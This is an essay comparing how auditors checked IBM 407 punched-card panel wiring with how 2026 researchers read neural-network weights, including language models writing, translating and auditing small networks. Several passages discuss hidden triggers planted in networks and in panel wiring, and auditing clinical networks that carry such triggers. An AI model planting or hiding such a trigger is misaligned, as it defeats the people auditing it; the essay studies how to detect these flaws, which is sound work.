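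The circuit is a hidden trigger, like those that researchers have planted in neural networks. The employee cannot hide it from this kind of search by moving it elsewhere on the panel. If the selector interrupts the amount on its way from the card, rather than the add impulse, the auditor finds the selector at the counter's entry hubs. If the circuit clears the counter at the wrong moment, the auditor finds a wire at the hub that clears it.

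The wiring does not prove that anyone is stealing, however. Item 5793 might be a returnable crate whose deposit the wholesaler records in another ledger, and then leaving it out would be correct. Selectors that made a counter skip certain cards were ordinary. The auditor can describe the exception exactly but has to ask somebody why it is there, just as Shirriff would have had to ask about the 2 and the 5.

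### Faults outside the wiring

Tracing assumes that the machine does what its panel is wired to do. The engineer who remembered the extra-deep covers wrote that he had to understand what a customer thought he had wired and, if the wiring was correct, find out why the machine still did the job wrong. For example, if the relay in the selector that handles the wholesaler's credits fails to move when the card with the credit arrives, the machine adds $10.00 instead of subtracting it. Invoice 2116 then comes to $28.60 instead of $8.60, although the panel looks the same. A single test card with a credit on it would expose the fault, but only if the relay also failed during the test.

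Reading the diagram instead of the panel could also mislead auditors. IBM recommended paper diagrams as a permanent record of how a panel was wired. Its drawing rules let one line stand for all the parallel wires between two fields, so the four wires that carry an amount appear as one. If somebody crosses the wires from columns 75 and 76, the amount $17.50 goes into the counter as $71.50, but the diagram still looks right. Almost any test card would reveal this mistake. Tracing the wires would too, if the reader checked all four instead of assuming they ran in order.

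A reading also applies only to the panel the auditor saw. A photograph in *1950's tax preparation* shows shelves full of one company's panels, and a dishonest employee with two similar panels could give the auditor the correctly wired one and run the ledger with the other. To rely on the reading, the auditor would have to see the panel go into the machine or have some way of recognising it after the run.

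The hardest fault to find in the wires is a rule that was wrong from the start or has since become wrong. Another reader of Shirriff's article recalled that his wife supported IBM's punched-card customers in the 1960s. One New Year's Eve, a customer realised that from the next year it would have to calculate the social security tax to three decimal places instead of two. His wife spent hours working on the wiring of the payroll panel for a 403, trying to get one more digit to print. An auditor who had traced every wire on that panel the day before would have found nothing wrong with it, unless he had also read the new tax rules.

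## How did auditors of the 1940s to 1960s check punched-card machines?

Auditors of the 1940s to 1960s mostly compared the figures that went into the machine department with the figures that came out, and some also ran test cards through the machine. There is little sign that they traced wires, although an auditor who traced the wires to counter 6D would have found the circuit that kept item 5793 out of the ledger.

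Many accountants thought the machine's workings were not their business. For her master's thesis, *A Study of Effects of Mechanical Devices in Accounting on Auditing*, Wacek (1959) reviewed the professional literature and surveyed accountants in Kansas. Citing V. S. Hockley's 1954 writing on machines and auditors, she described the stages between the original records and the final results as "mechanical detail". In this view, an auditor needed to know only that the records at both ends were correct.

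Accountants also trusted the machines. In *Accounting Machinery of Today* (1937), a committee of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants called errors by punched-card machines "infrequent" and said the machine usually signalled them. That may have been true of breakdowns, but a machine with an incorrectly wired panel accurately performs the wrong operations without signalling an error.

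The same society invited IBM to explain its machines in December 1945. Davison (1945), in *Principles of the IBM Punched Card Method*, told members that nobody standing ten feet away could tell whether an accounting machine was printing a payroll or a stock report. C. C. Sparks, an IBM salesman whose talk appears alongside Davison's, presented it as an advantage that an operator could direct the machine "as he chooses" by changing switches and wiring. His talk explained how auditors could use the machines and gave detailed procedures for payrolls and stock, but it did not suggest that an auditor should look at the wiring.

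### Control totals and separate duties

A control total is a sum that someone outside the machine department calculates to compare with the machine's total. For the wholesaler's five cards, a clerk in the sales office adds up the sales slips on an adding machine and gets $82.80. The 407 prints totals of $54.20 and $28.60, which also come to $82.80.

Suppose that card 4, for $18.60, is for item 5793, and the wholesaler runs the cards for the ledger on the dishonest panel. The machine's total is $64.20, and anyone who compares it with the clerk's figure sees that $18.60 is missing. Two hundred random test cards would probably have missed this circuit, but the control total reveals it the first time it takes effect, because the comparison uses the real transactions. The control total would also reveal the missing carry wire, which makes each invoice one cent short and the total $82.78.

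A control total can't show that the machine put each amount in the right place. If somebody swaps cards 3 and 4, the 407 prints four wrong invoice totals, but they still add up to $82.80. IBM's *Document and Accounting Controls* (1961) recommends a "hash" total to catch some errors of this kind. This is a sum of code numbers that has no meaning except as a check. The invoice numbers on the five cards add up to 10,577. If a punch operator types 2161 instead of 2116 on card 4, the amounts still match the control total, but the hash total rises to 10,622. Swapping cards doesn't change the hash total, so to catch a swap the department would have to check the order of the deck, which IBM also recommended.

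These comparisons work only if the person who runs the machine doesn't also supply the control total. An operator who did both could leave item 5793 out of both sums, and the totals would still match. Separation of duties means dividing the work so that no single employee controls a whole transaction and each person's work checks somebody else's. At the wholesaler's, the sales office would write the slips and add them up, the machine department would punch and run the cards, and a ledger clerk would compare the totals. The employee who rewired the panel already needed an accomplice to punch the cards, and would now also need the sales office to leave the same slips out of its sum or the ledger clerk to ignore the difference.

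The accounting firm Price Waterhouse wrote a booklet for IBM in about 1958, *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*, which recommends a similar division between starting a transaction, processing it and reviewing the result. The firm called the comparison of totals "the basic control" on a machine's output. This division did not require anyone to understand the machine, which must have been part of its appeal to auditors.

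### The audit trail

An audit trail helps people find out why two totals disagree. It is the set of records that lets them trace a figure in the accounts back to the document that justifies it, such as a sales slip.

IBM described an audit trail for customers' unpaid bills. Each day the department prints a register of that day's sales, checks its total against one worked out beforehand, and writes the total on a control sheet. It does the same with the day's receipts. At the end of the period, the customers' balances should add up to the sales on the control sheet minus the receipts.

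Suppose the control sheet shows sales of $400 on Monday and $500 on Tuesday, and receipts of $300. The balances should total $600, but the machine's list totals $581.40. The department sorts the sales cards by date and totals each day. Monday's cards total $400, but Tuesday's total $481.40, so the error is in Tuesday's cards. Comparing them with Tuesday's register shows which card is missing. The register lists everything punched in each card, so an operator can punch the lost one again. An auditor who doubts the entry can ask for the slip.

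Accountants often asked IBM what happened if a card got lost. IBM answered, much as Sparks did in 1945, that the source document was what mattered and that the totals would reveal the loss.

Sparks also encouraged auditors to use the client's machines to follow the trail. To audit a month's payroll, they could run the pay cards again for a total and use a collator, which compared and merged decks of cards, to check for gaps in the cheque numbers. Sorting the cards by hours and by rate of pay could reduce thousands of multiplications to perhaps a hundred, which an auditor could check by hand. At one company with about 75,000 kinds of item in stock, worth $15 million in total, an auditor had the cards sorted by value. About 5 per cent of the items accounted for 80 per cent of the money, so the auditor had all of those counted and only samples of the rest.

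Sparks did not mention the obvious risk of making the auditor's own work depend on the client's wiring. If the auditor totals the wholesaler's cards again on the panel that skips item 5793, the machine will skip it again and the two wrong totals will agree. To catch the error, the auditor would need either a separate panel with wiring simple enough to check or a total from the slips.

### Test decks

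A test deck is a set of made-up cards whose correct results the auditor works out in advance. A deck for the wholesaler's invoices, with the selector for credits in place, might look like this.

| Test cards | Correct total | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Charges of $17.50 and $18.20 | $35.70 | Addition |
| A charge of $18.60 and a credit of $10.00 | $8.60 | The selector |
| A credit of $10.00 | $10.00 credit | Negative totals |
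| 91 charges of $99.00 | $9,009.00 | A very large invoice |

The machine would fail the last test and print a credit of $990.99, because the total is above the six-wheel counter's limit. The deck has 96 cards and takes less than a minute to run, but only an auditor who suspected a limit would think to include 91 cards for one invoice. The auditor could most easily come to suspect one from the wiring diagram, which shows how many wheels the counter has.

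Auditors could also include cards that ought to fail. If one card has no invoice number, the panel described earlier makes the machine print the amount as a separate invoice without a number. The machine does not stop or mark the card, so the auditor learns that somebody has to catch such cards before the run.

Machine departments used test cards too. In the procedure IBM described, the operator inserted the control panel, ran cards covering "all or most conditions" that could arise, and compared the results with the correct results before starting the real work. Some departments did this every morning and others before particular runs. An outside auditor could not simply accept such a test, because the people being audited had run it. Wacek wrote that the auditor must watch the machine while it processes the deck.

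Running a test deck is black-box testing, like much AI testing today, although a client could easily have lifted the cover off a panel to show an auditor the wiring.

### What the Kansas firms did

Wacek's survey shows how much of this advice ordinary firms followed. In February 1959 she wrote to 132 certified public accountants on the Kansas register, one from each firm, and later sent two reminders. She received 85 responses, of which 57 were usable. The other 28 came from people who didn't want to take part or weren't in public practice.

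Most of these firms rarely audited clients that used punched cards. Only 14 had any clients with punched-card or electronic equipment. Such clients made up 20 per cent of the total at one firm and 10 per cent or less at the other 13. Twelve firms had only clients who kept their books by hand.

Thirty-one firms said they checked the accuracy of machines in some way at every audit, and seven said they had no specific procedure for it. In Wacek's questionnaire, "accounting machines" meant keyboard machines such as the Burroughs Sensimatic, which were much more common among clients. Only 14 firms had clients with anything more advanced, so at least 17 of the 31, a majority, must have been describing checks on keyboard machines rather than on machines like the 407.

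Firms that did not check the machines said that checking the additions in the accounts already tested them indirectly, or that the client's own controls would expose a fault immediately. This argument is reasonable for a broken machine, but weaker for a panel that works correctly except on one item, unless the client's controls include an independent total.

Eleven of 16 firms used test decks. Wacek does not say which 16 firms these were, but 16 also answered her question about when to audit punched-card records, so they may have been the ones that felt able to comment on such equipment. The numbers are small and somewhat inconsistent. Twenty firms said they used clients' punched-card or electronic equipment during audits, but only 14 had reported having any clients with it. Wacek did not claim that her findings applied beyond the firms that replied.

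The firms' main objection to test decks was that they proved the machine accurate only at the time of the test. This objection is serious because relays could stick and panels could be swapped. Firms therefore used test decks mostly when a client was installing a machine and had no earlier results to compare. Once the machine was in regular use, they could check its results on real transaction cards instead. Some firms also said that test decks did not suit certain businesses, such as brokerage houses.

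Wacek also asked the firms what other methods they used to check accuracy, and no firm mentioned reading the wiring in the answers she reported. Five firms required their auditors to have special training in punched-card systems and 16 did not, so few of their staff could have read a panel without help.

### Around the machine or through it

When an auditor checked only a machine's input and output records, accountants called it auditing "around" the machine. For example, the auditor would use the sales slips for invoice 2115 to work out that the total should be $54.20, then compare that with the total the client's machine had printed. The check was the same whether a 407 or a clerk had done the calculation. It was possible because the slips were on paper and anyone who had them could work out the right answer.

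Auditing "through" the machine means testing the processing itself, usually by running test data. *Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' guide to electronic data processing, has separate chapters on auditing without using the computer and on using it to test the client's system. A diagram in the chapter on auditing without the computer shows the program as a black box. An auditor who runs test data does not need to read the program either, because in both approaches the evidence comes from comparing results. Even an auditor who worked "through" a 407 could therefore do so without reading its panel.

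Some writers wanted auditors to go further. Wacek says that auditors must know enough about punched-card techniques to determine "proper machine wiring", in a paragraph that draws on a 1954 article by Alexander Bell about auditing records kept on tabulating machines. Her footnote to Bell comes earlier in that paragraph, so the remark about wiring may be Bell's or her own. A few pages later she cites a 1958 article by J. W. Margetts for the opposite view, that an auditor did not need to be able to read a program or verify its accuracy. The auditor needed to know only how the program was constructed and what checks it could include, because other checks could establish its accuracy.

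Margetts was writing about computers, so the two articles do not directly contradict each other, but both bear on whether checks on results can replace reading. Such checks are usually enough for an ordinary mistake. If the wires from columns 75 and 76 are crossed, a control total will reveal the error in the first run, and the auditor doesn't need to know which wires caused it.

The argument for reading a panel's wiring is stronger when the panel bypasses a check. Wacek thought that auditors need only ask whether a machine's built-in checks were working. According to IBM, the 407 stopped if its print wheels were about to print a total that differed from the one in the counter. But a further check, which ensured that the total agreed with the printed items, was optional. A supervisor could therefore honestly answer that every built-in check was working while the panel bypassed this one. Tracing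 a few wires would reveal the bypass, just as it shows what a panel adds up in *1950's tax preparation*.

Margetts's side had practical arguments too. An auditor with a few punched-card clients among dozens of others would have had to learn a skill for occasional use, and a correct panel would still not prove that the cards had not been falsified. Wacek, who ended up closer to Margetts, concluded that auditors should understand the principles of the machines but need not be experts in operating them, and that it was enough for the original records and final results to be correct.

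### Who could change a panel?

Reading a panel once would not have been enough, because anybody with access to it could move a wire the next day. The clearest rule on this, in the Price Waterhouse booklet, concerned the IBM 305 RAMAC, a computer that took some of its instructions from memory and some from a wired panel. The firm advised supervisors or auditors to keep a copy of the approved program and a diagram of the approved wiring, and to compare them from time to time with what the machine was using. It also advised supervisors to test and approve every change to the program before it was used. With such a diagram, an auditor could notice a change in the wiring without understanding how the wiring worked.

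It is hard to tell how many departments with a 407 did anything similar. IBM wanted a signature on every request to change a selling price, and a printed list of the old and new prices for the department that had asked. Its examples of what needed this protection also include discounts and credit limits, but not wiring. So a dishonest employee who needed permission to change a price could have rewired the machine to change which sales it counted without needing permission.

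Surviving panels suggest that departments were more concerned with using the right panel correctly. One at the Computer History Museum, found in a rack, is labelled "Weekly Statement Panel", with an instruction to take a final total by hand before entering data, presumably to clear the counters. The label on the museum's *IBM 402 Control Panel* lists two jobs, a monthly statement and a ledger, with a different switch setting for each. Neither label gives a date or the name of anyone who approved the wiring.

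These works document no case of an employee stealing by rewiring a panel. Wacek reports that employees had embezzled money by manipulating records in mechanised systems, but she does not describe how they did it. She also reports that a 1956 article by E. S. Harris blamed weak internal control. Rewiring may have been rare because punching a false card was easier, but auditors who did not examine panels were also unlikely to discover it.

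Two specialist works that could change this account are missing from the evidence. *Punched Card Accounting from the Audit Viewpoint* (Vannais, 1940) is the first part of a two-part article in the *Journal of Accountancy*. *The audit and the punched card* (Corcoran and Istvan, 1961) is a 76-page introduction. Either might contain instructions for examining a panel, but nothing in Wacek's survey suggests that the Kansas firms followed such instructions.

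### When stored programs replaced panels

Computers that kept their instructions in memory made auditing around the machine harder, because they left fewer records on paper. A punched-card department handled a job in several runs, and an auditor could look at the cards or printed lists between them. The RAMAC could take a customer's order, reduce the stock balance, print the invoice and charge the customer's account without stopping. As Price Waterhouse pointed out, the invoice might be the only thing it printed. Each new balance also replaced the old one, so unless someone had kept a separate record, an auditor could not check last week's balance.

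The instructions also became harder to inspect. Haskins & Sells' *Internal Control in Electronic Accounting Systems* (1965), a guide from another large accounting firm, describes processing inside a computer as invisible. An auditor could still read the program, but only with some knowledge of the machine and programming. Programmers also tended to leave out plain-language explanations. The firm let each auditor judge how much of the program to review. It also extended the separation of duties to programmers, who were not to have access to the machines or the accounting records.

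A program in memory was also easier to change unnoticed. Somebody had to move a wire to change a panel, and a panel on a shelf stayed as it was. Price Waterhouse warned that a person or a fault could alter a stored program while it was running, or while it sat in memory during another job. The RAMAC's programs could also modify their own instructions in normal operation.

By the time of Davis, auditors listed unauthorised program changes among possible errors, and Davis's chapter on test data had a section on obtaining and controlling the client's program. This was a response to the Kansas firms' objection, since a test is of little use if the client runs a different program afterwards. The same chapter described controlled reprocessing, in which the auditor supervises a second run of the client's real data and compares the results with those of the first.

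## What makes learned weights harder to read than wiring?

The stored programs that replaced panels were harder to inspect, but a programmer had still chosen every instruction. Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network one by one. There are also far more of them than there were settings on a panel, and they are stored as numbers instead of wires. The weights could therefore be hard to read because there are so many, because they are numbers or because they come from training. Most networks combine all three, so it is hard to tell which one matters. This became easier in November 2026, when researchers began to study networks whose weights a language model had written according to a plan. These networks have the same size and storage as trained ones but a different origin.

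### How much a panel can hold

A panel's size, for this purpose, is the number of different ways to wire it. Suppose that every wire joins two holes, that any hole can be joined to any other, and that all 2,236 holes are in use. The first hole then has 2,235 possible partners. With that pair out of the way, the next free hole has 2,233, the one after that 2,231, and so on until the last two holes have only each other. The number of possible wirings is

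2,235 × 2,233 × 2,231 × … × 3 × 1,

which is about 10^3,259. A bit is one choice between two alternatives, so ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Distinguishing 10^3,259 takes about 10,800 bits, or roughly 11,000.

The assumptions matter less than they seem to. Allowing for the many empty holes in real panels only raises the figure to about 10,900, and branching wires would raise it further. But most of these wirings would do nothing useful, and some neighbouring holes lead to the same circuit, so the number of different jobs is much smaller.

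| Configuration | Bits | Compared with a full panel |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's 30 invoice wires | 530 | One twentieth |
| A full 407 panel | 11,000 | 1 |
| A network of 20,486 weights, 16 bits each | 328,000 | 30 times |
| A model of a trillion weights, 16 bits each | 16 trillion | 1.5 billion times |

An auditor who spent a minute on each setting, working without breaks, would finish the full panel's 1,118 wires in under 19 hours. The small network would take two weeks, and the trillion-weight model about 1.9 million years.

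The largest models are too big for anyone to read number by number. Size doesn't explain well why the small network is hard to understand, because someone could read all its numbers in two weeks of tedious work, and few people would expect to understand the trained network afterwards. Size also matters less if a reader can take one part at a time. The auditor who traced counter 6D, for example, could ignore every wire that didn't lead there.

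### Wires as numbers

Anyone could store a 407's wiring as a table of numbers, with a row and a column for each of the 2,236 holes. Each entry is 1 if a wire runs from the row's hole to the column's hole, and 0 otherwise. The table for the wholesaler's invoices has about five million entries, and 30 of them are 1. It holds the same information as the panel, though most auditors would rather have the panel. Anyone who knows which hole each row and column stands for can trace counter 6D in the table.

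A wire is either present or absent, but a weight can express degrees of connection, and a weight of 0.08 is neither clearly a connection nor clearly the absence of one. Weights don't have to take such values, though. A network filled with zeros and a few large numbers would be stored in the same way, but its contents would look much more like wiring.

### A network written to a plan

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small networks directly, without training them. One of these networks plays Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Astra received a description of the game and its source code, and wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without being able to run the network to test it.

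*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes in a review of the evidence that the network averaged 517.4 points over 1,000 games. A network of the same structure scored 25.3 after 500 million steps of training by trial and error. The gap is weak evidence about writing weights versus training them in general, because the training was probably badly tuned and other researchers' trained networks have scored about 679 on a similar version of the game. The result is interesting to auditors because there is now a working network whose weights follow a plan.

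A team at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the work. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that three new Breakout networks by Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. To rule out that Astra was remembering a network from its training data, the team also invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's ordinary Breakout network scored almost nothing on either, but the networks Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both.

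The original Breakout network uses 815 of its 20,486 weights, and the rest are zero. Of the 32 units in its first layer, 26 do nothing, two track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will come down after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Some of the weights are as large as 1,000, which makes the units behave like switches. On the logistic curve, a common gradual replacement for the jump from 0 to 1, a sum of 200 gives practically 1 and a sum of −200 gives practically 0. A sum of 0.08 gives 0.52, which leaves the unit half on.

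Goworek and colleagues then asked two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to turn the network back into an ordinary Python program. The models had the weights, the network's structure and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game, and a later check found that they had complied. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tried.

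The translations also showed that the network follows the ball and ignores the bricks, since neither model found any connection to them. An auditor can establish this kind of absence on a panel by accounting for every wire at a hub. The method also worked on bad networks. The two models translated Breakout networks made by three other language models. The networks scored 336, 14 and 1, and the programs reproduced their mistakes in every state tested.

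### What training leaves in the same container

A trained network of the same kind looks quite different, according to Goworek and colleagues.

| | Share of weights in use | Median size of those weights | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

A reader cannot skip the small weights in the trained network. A hundred inputs with weights of 0.08 can together add 8 to a sum, as much as one input with a very large weight.

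An unwired card column on a 407 has no effect, but training has no equivalent of leaving a hole empty. The weights usually start as small random numbers, and a weight keeps its starting value if its input never appears in the examples. Suppose the invoice unit has a third input, for invoices in a foreign currency, with a starting weight of 0.07. If no training example is in a foreign currency, the weight stays at 0.07, and the first real invoice of that kind has its limit lowered by $70 because of a random starting value.

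The trained network seems harder to read than the written one largely because of how its weights arose. Both networks are stored as numbers, so that cannot explain the difference, and neither can file size. The size of the part in use is a better explanation, because the positions and values of Astra's 815 weights come to only about 18,000 bits, fewer than two full panels. But that part is small in the written network because Astra planned it, and large in the trained one because training spread its corrections across the whole network.

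However, Goworek and colleagues do not report asking a model to translate a trained Breakout network into Python, so nobody has shown that the same readers would fail at this. Models that looked at other trained game networks mostly recovered the layout of the board and missed many of the rules, which suggests the readers would have trouble with Breakout too.

An older experiment separates origin from the other two explanations in a different way. In the 1990s, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve a score, to configure the switches that connected components in a small corner of a chip. The circuit had to tell a low tone from a high one. Its configuration took 1,800 bits, about a sixth of a full 407 panel, and consisted of connections rather than weights. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but the researchers could not fully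 explain how it measured time, even after probing it with many instruments. This was partly because it depended on physical quirks of that one chip, so its configuration was not a complete record, whereas a weight file is complete given the program that runs it. Even so, the circuit was hard to read despite its small size and visible connections.

### When training finds a short program

Training sometimes produces something readable. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on tasks such as sorting a list or finding the most common character in a string. They then translated each network exactly into a simple programming language and removed every part that made little difference to its answers.

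The exact translation of one network that finds the most common character ran to 16,201,616 lines. The shortened program had three lines, which only counted the characters and chose the one with the highest count. So a learned network can contain a simple rule hidden under a great deal of clutter.

The method worked for all eight tasks in this set where a network trained on short strings could also handle longer ones. It failed for the three where no network could. On a second set of tasks, based on simple formal languages, it worked for nine of the 14 networks that could handle longer strings and for none of the three that couldn't. Training apparently leads to a readable rule fairly often when a short rule exists and the network has found it. But the standard was lower than for Astra's network. Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it agreed with the network on 90 per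 cent of inputs, which would leave plenty of room for a hidden trigger.

### One unit, several jobs

In Astra's network, each of the six working units has one job. A trained network more often has a distributed representation, in which many units together record one fact and each unit helps record several.

Suppose the wholesaler's customer extends its rule for checking invoices. A new supplier still counts as an extra $3,000 on the invoice, and a foreign supplier now counts as an extra $2,000. One network could calculate the extra amount, in thousands of dollars, with a unit for "new" multiplied by 3 and a unit for "foreign" multiplied by 2. Another could calculate the same amount with a unit P that adds "new" and "foreign", multiplied by 2.5, and a unit Q that subtracts "foreign" from "new", multiplied by 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, P and Q pass on their results without a threshold.

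| Supplier | P | Q | 2.5 × P + 0.5 × Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, domestic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, domestic | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Established, foreign | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| New, foreign | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The two networks give the same result for every invoice, but only the first is easy to read. In the second, when P is 1, the supplier could be new or foreign, and only Q shows which. The weight of 2.5 does not correspond to any clause of the rule. Removing the unit for "foreign" from the first network would remove the $2,000 for foreign suppliers and change nothing else. Removing Q from the second would lower the extra amount for new suppliers to $2,500 and raise it to $2,500 for foreign ones.

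Training reduces the error, and both networks have the same error, so training does not favour the readable one. A reader who knew the rule could untangle P and Q by solving two equations. But with 32 units and no list of the facts they record, it is not clear which equations to solve.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) gives real examples of such mixing. It compares written and trained versions of the same 57,289-weight network, which had to play 20 unpublished puzzle games on a screen with 16 colours. In the written versions, 97 per cent of the weights were exactly zero. Most of the first-layer detectors that responded to colour either treated at least eight colours alike or repeated one pattern for each of several colours. In the trained versions, every detector took in all 16 colours and gave each one a different pattern of weights.

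When Lehmann redrew familiar levels in a new style, the success rate of one set of trained networks fell from 92 per cent to 13 per cent, while that of the networks Astra wrote fell by one point. The comparison is not entirely fair to the trained networks, because they had seen only 15 to 30 starting positions per game, while the language models had read the games' source code and knew the appearance would vary.

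### Units without fixed places

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If P and Q swap places in the second invoice network and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the list of outgoing weights changes from 2.5, 0.5 to 0.5, 2.5, but every decision stays the same. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of language models' ability to work with weights, lists this among the ways different weights can represent the same function.

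The units in a layer of 32 can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways. A network with two such layers, like the ones that play Breakout, can therefore be stored as about 7 × 10^70 different weight files that all produce the same play. An auditor who compared two of these files number by number would find differences almost everywhere, but could not conclude from them that the networks behave differently.

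A panel has a little of the same freedom. The wholesaler could total the invoices in another six-wheel counter instead of 6D without changing the printout. But an auditor could still identify the counter from the label on the panel and look up in the manual what its hubs do on every 407. Nobody could write such a manual for the units of a network, because the seventh unit will do something different in the next network, or in the same one trained again from a different random start.

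Written networks can also be ordered arbitrarily. Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote Breakout networks with similar plans but different wiring, and readers still translated both. The arbitrary order makes it harder to apply knowledge of one network to another, but it can't be the main reason trained networks are hard to read.

### No labels and nobody to ask

If the invoice unit's inputs aren't named, its weights of 1 and 3 and its bias of −5 don't show that it deals with invoices. A carrier could use the same calculation to select parcels for inspection, choosing any that weigh at least five kilograms, or at least two if they are fragile.

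*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the same problem in a larger network. Ahmed trained the network to sort pictures into ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. In the usual order, the vehicles are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9. Ahmed moved them to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy at about 82 per cent, and gave the weights to Opus 5.5 without the class names. The model correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together. But it then named the classes according to the usual order, so it called output 2 a bird when it was an aeroplane, and every other name it gave was also wrong. Ken Shirriff had the same difficulty with the five totals on the tax panel, though that panel had a label.

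A panel also had somebody who wired it and could explain it, and a network written by a language model has an author of a sort. Lehmann tested the models' descriptions of their own networks by predicting what would happen if particular parts stopped working, and 14 of 17 predictions were correct. One description named a group of weights that spread information across the screen, and setting those weights to zero reduced success on new levels from 97 per cent to 0.

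Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. A language model described each written network in at most 200 words, and a fresh copy of the model had to rebuild the network from the description. For 13 tasks with known methods, such as multiplication and sorting, all the rebuilt networks scored 100 per cent.

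One of the original networks finds the largest number that divides two others. It replaces the pair with their difference and the smaller of the two, and repeats this 1,000 times. Starting from 12 and 8, it gets 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, then 4 and 0, so the answer is 4. The description also shows that 1,000 rounds are just enough for 999 and 1 but too few for 5,000 and 1, which would only have reached 4,000 and 1 when the network stopped. Mehta and colleagues tested only numbers of up to three digits, so their test could not have shown this limit. The fault resembles that of the six-wheel counter that turned an invoice for $9,000 into a credit, and an auditor could find either one by reading.

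*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which applies weight-space programming to steering a real tractor, points out that every weight in a trained controller is in use and no one can explain why any single weight has its value. The engineers who train a controller can explain why they chose the examples and the measure of error, but they know no more than an outsider about why one weight is 0.08.

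### Jobs that nobody can write down

Written networks are much easier to read, but people still train networks because training can make them far more accurate. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any of the images. The three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent on 10,000 test images, while a network of the same structure scored 96.7 per cent after training. Even a very simple method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, reached 82 per cent.

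Astra's networks recognised most of the 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. It is easy to say that a 9 has a loop at the top and a tail, but much harder to say how open the loop can be before the digit becomes a 4. People recognise digits without being able to state the rule, so an author has no complete rule to put into the weights.

More effort narrows the gap. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, gave a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, 50 attempts at writing a different digit network, and after each one showed it the network's accuracy and which digits the network confused. The three runs ended with accuracy between 88 and 91 per cent. But in each run the model used 22 to 27 of the attempts to take measurements, then built its classifier from them. A weight in that network has a better explanation than one in a trained network,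 because it comes from a particular measurement, but it still traces to the data rather than to a written requirement.

Lehmann tried to combine the two approaches, with an author writing a readable network and training improving it, but the attempts went badly. A standard training method reduced the success of written networks from about half of the games to almost none at its first checkpoint. When Lehmann kept the structures that Astra had designed for itself and trained the weights from random starting values, the networks solved 1 per cent of the new levels, against 89 per cent with Astra's own weights. Many of these designs consist of hard switches, which make a network readable but also hard to train, because training relies on gradual functions to determine which way to adjust each weight.

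When someone can state the rule for a job, an ordinary program does it better than a network with written weights and is easier to read. In Lehmann's games, the four strongest language models solved 97 to 100 per cent of new levels with ordinary programs, but 33 to 56 per cent with written weights in the fixed network. Networks are most useful for the other jobs, where an auditor has no complete rule to compare the weights with. A 407's panel is readable partly because businesses used it for jobs whose rules someone could state, such as totalling an invoice, and no customer could have wired it to read the handwriting on a sales slip.

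## Can small trained networks be audited from their weights?

Networks can also learn tasks that have written rules, and an auditor can compare the weights with those rules. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks for one such task in radiotherapy and had a language model audit them.

A radiotherapy request sets a minimum dose for the tumour and maximum doses for the healthy tissue around it, and some combinations are impossible to achieve. The networks had to send each request either to automated planning or to a physicist. A written protocol required a physicist if and only if at least one of four rules applied.

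| Rule | Send the request to a physicist if |
|---|---|
| Cap | the minimum dose for the target is higher than the maximum allowed there |
| Jaw | the target overlaps the jawbone so much that the jawbone must exceed its own limit |
| Cord | the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows |
| Missing structure | the request sets a goal for a structure missing from the patient's data |

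Hospitals check such models on cases with known answers, much as auditors once ran test decks. This works badly when the same coincidence appears in both the training cases and the test cases. Some networks for reading chest X-rays, for example, learned to recognise a metal marker on the patient instead of the disease, and they would pass any test whose images had the same marker. Nusrat and Nusrat asked whether reading the weights could expose such shortcuts.

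Each network had eight inputs, two layers of 16 units, and one output score. A positive score sent the request to the physicist. The first layer had 8 × 16 weights and 16 biases, the second had 16 × 16 weights and 16 biases, and the score had 16 weights and one bias, for a total of 433 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 6,928 bits, less than two thirds of what a 407 panel can hold.

Eighteen of the 21 networks in the main experiment each had one flaw, which came from their training data. Twelve ignored one of the four rules for all or most of the requests that depended on it. Three applied the cord rule too late, and three had a hidden trigger that let through some requests with a missing structure. The other three networks were healthy, as were two from a pilot experiment.

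The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol, the names and scales of the inputs, the network's structure and every weight to four decimal places. Ken Shirriff had neither named inputs nor a protocol when he traced the tax panel. Claude had no sample data and could not run code. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol, describe the requests it got wrong, and return the smallest set of changes that would repair the network. Nusrat and Nusrat then checked every claim and repair on about 420,000 made-up requests.

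### A threshold that comes too late

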